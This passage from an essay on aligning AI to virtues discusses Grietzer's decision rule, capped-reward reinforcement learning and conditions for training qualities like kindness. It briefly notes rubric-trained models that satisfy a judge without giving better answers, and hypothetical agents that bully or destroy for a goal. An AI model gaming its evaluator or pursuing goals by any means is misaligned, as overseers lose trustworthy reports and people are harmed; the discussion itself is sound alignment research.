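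This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank whole worlds by how much philosophy or kindness they contain. But Grietzer's rule also includes a total, the expected kindness of the agent's later actions, and his notes limit such comparisons to cases where the quantity is well defined. If an AI could copy itself, the quantity would soon stop being well defined, because it isn't clear whether the kind acts of a thousand copies would count as its own. The limit on the second term makes this less important, because the term is at most 3 however one counts. A consequentialist could adopt a similar limit, or compare totals only within a single tradition, but would then have to stop ranking all possible worlds by their totals.

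*Aligning to Virtues* (2026) argues for training AI systems to have virtues such as integrity and kindness. One commenter gave a blunter version of the consequentialist's answer, asking whether anyone would want the US aviation regulator run by an AI that was unshakably honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, when what we care about is whether planes crash. Another replied that a cold calculator with the objective of preventing crashes would destroy all the planes. The first commenter called that a strawman.

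Both examples leave out something that the other side can easily include. A consequentialist can value flights as well as safety. An official who ignored crashes would not be a conscientious aviation regulator, so a good standard for the manner of regulating already requires attention to results.

### Training an agent to care about manner

In an appendix, Grietzer considers how reinforcement learning might produce such an agent. For example, a language model would rate each of the agent's actions for kindness, and that rating would be the reward. But a standard learner maximises its total reward, so it would still act unkindly now if that led to enough kindness later. Grietzer therefore suggests limiting the total reward with a function that levels off as the total grows.

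This differs from his decision rule. As long as the function keeps rising, however slowly, it ranks totals in the same order, so the agent still prefers a guaranteed total of 1,002 to a guaranteed total of 36. The agent would be less willing to gamble on a large total, but it would still bully the rival if success were guaranteed. To reproduce the rule, the designer would have to give the present action its own term at every step.

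Grietzer lists four conditions that a quality must meet to be a workable target for training:

- **Generalisation.** Rewarding the quality in some situations must make the agent show it in new ones.
- **Resources.** Actions with the quality must usually build up what the agent needs for more of them. An aspiring actor could become President of the United States and then get interest from great directors at once, but acting well in a regional theatre also leads to better roles.
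- **Compatibility with skill.** There must always be a way to become more capable without losing the quality, as a kind engineering manager can become more effective without becoming ruthless.
- **Better ratings.** The trained model must provide the basis for a new rating that human experts judge to be closer to what people mean by the quality, and the process must be repeatable.

In the notation of reward functions, the condition on resources is that actions with a high *r* also tend to lead to states with a high *V*. The last condition looks the hardest to meet. Models trained with rubrics have already learned to satisfy a judge without giving better answers, and a model that had learned to seem kind could pass the same mistake on to the next rating. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, also argue for a focus on virtues, partly because they see limitations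 in rule-based approaches to machine ethics.

A reader replying to Grietzer on Substack asked what it would mean for a machine "to machine machinically". The reader argued that if a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes an empty instruction to optimise optimally. This seems to mistake what *x* stands for, since *x* could be mathematics or kindness, and a machine might take part in either. The reader also asked a harder question, which is why selection should make machines' own forms of excellence, if they have any, match human virtues.

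Grietzer expects the pattern to be stable in any agent that learns, because when kind actions succeed in promoting kindness, that success reinforces kind action. An agent that pursues a result by any means may strengthen parts of itself that later work against it. He compares this to a democratic government that sets up a secret police force to hunt enemies of democracy and increases the force's funding whenever it reports finding one. The police then have a reason to keep finding enemies, and they may come to distort the government's efforts.

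In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes gives a different explanation of why people care how they do things. He attributes much of it to "Approval Reward", a brain signal that makes people feel good when others approve of them, or when they imagine that others would. Someone saving for a car, for example, usually feels proud as soon as they start saving, so they are rewarded before they get the car. He expects agents built by reinforcement learning to lack this signal unless programmers deliberately include it, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models partly share the human pattern because they learn by imitating people, but researchers disagree about whether it will last as the models become more capable.
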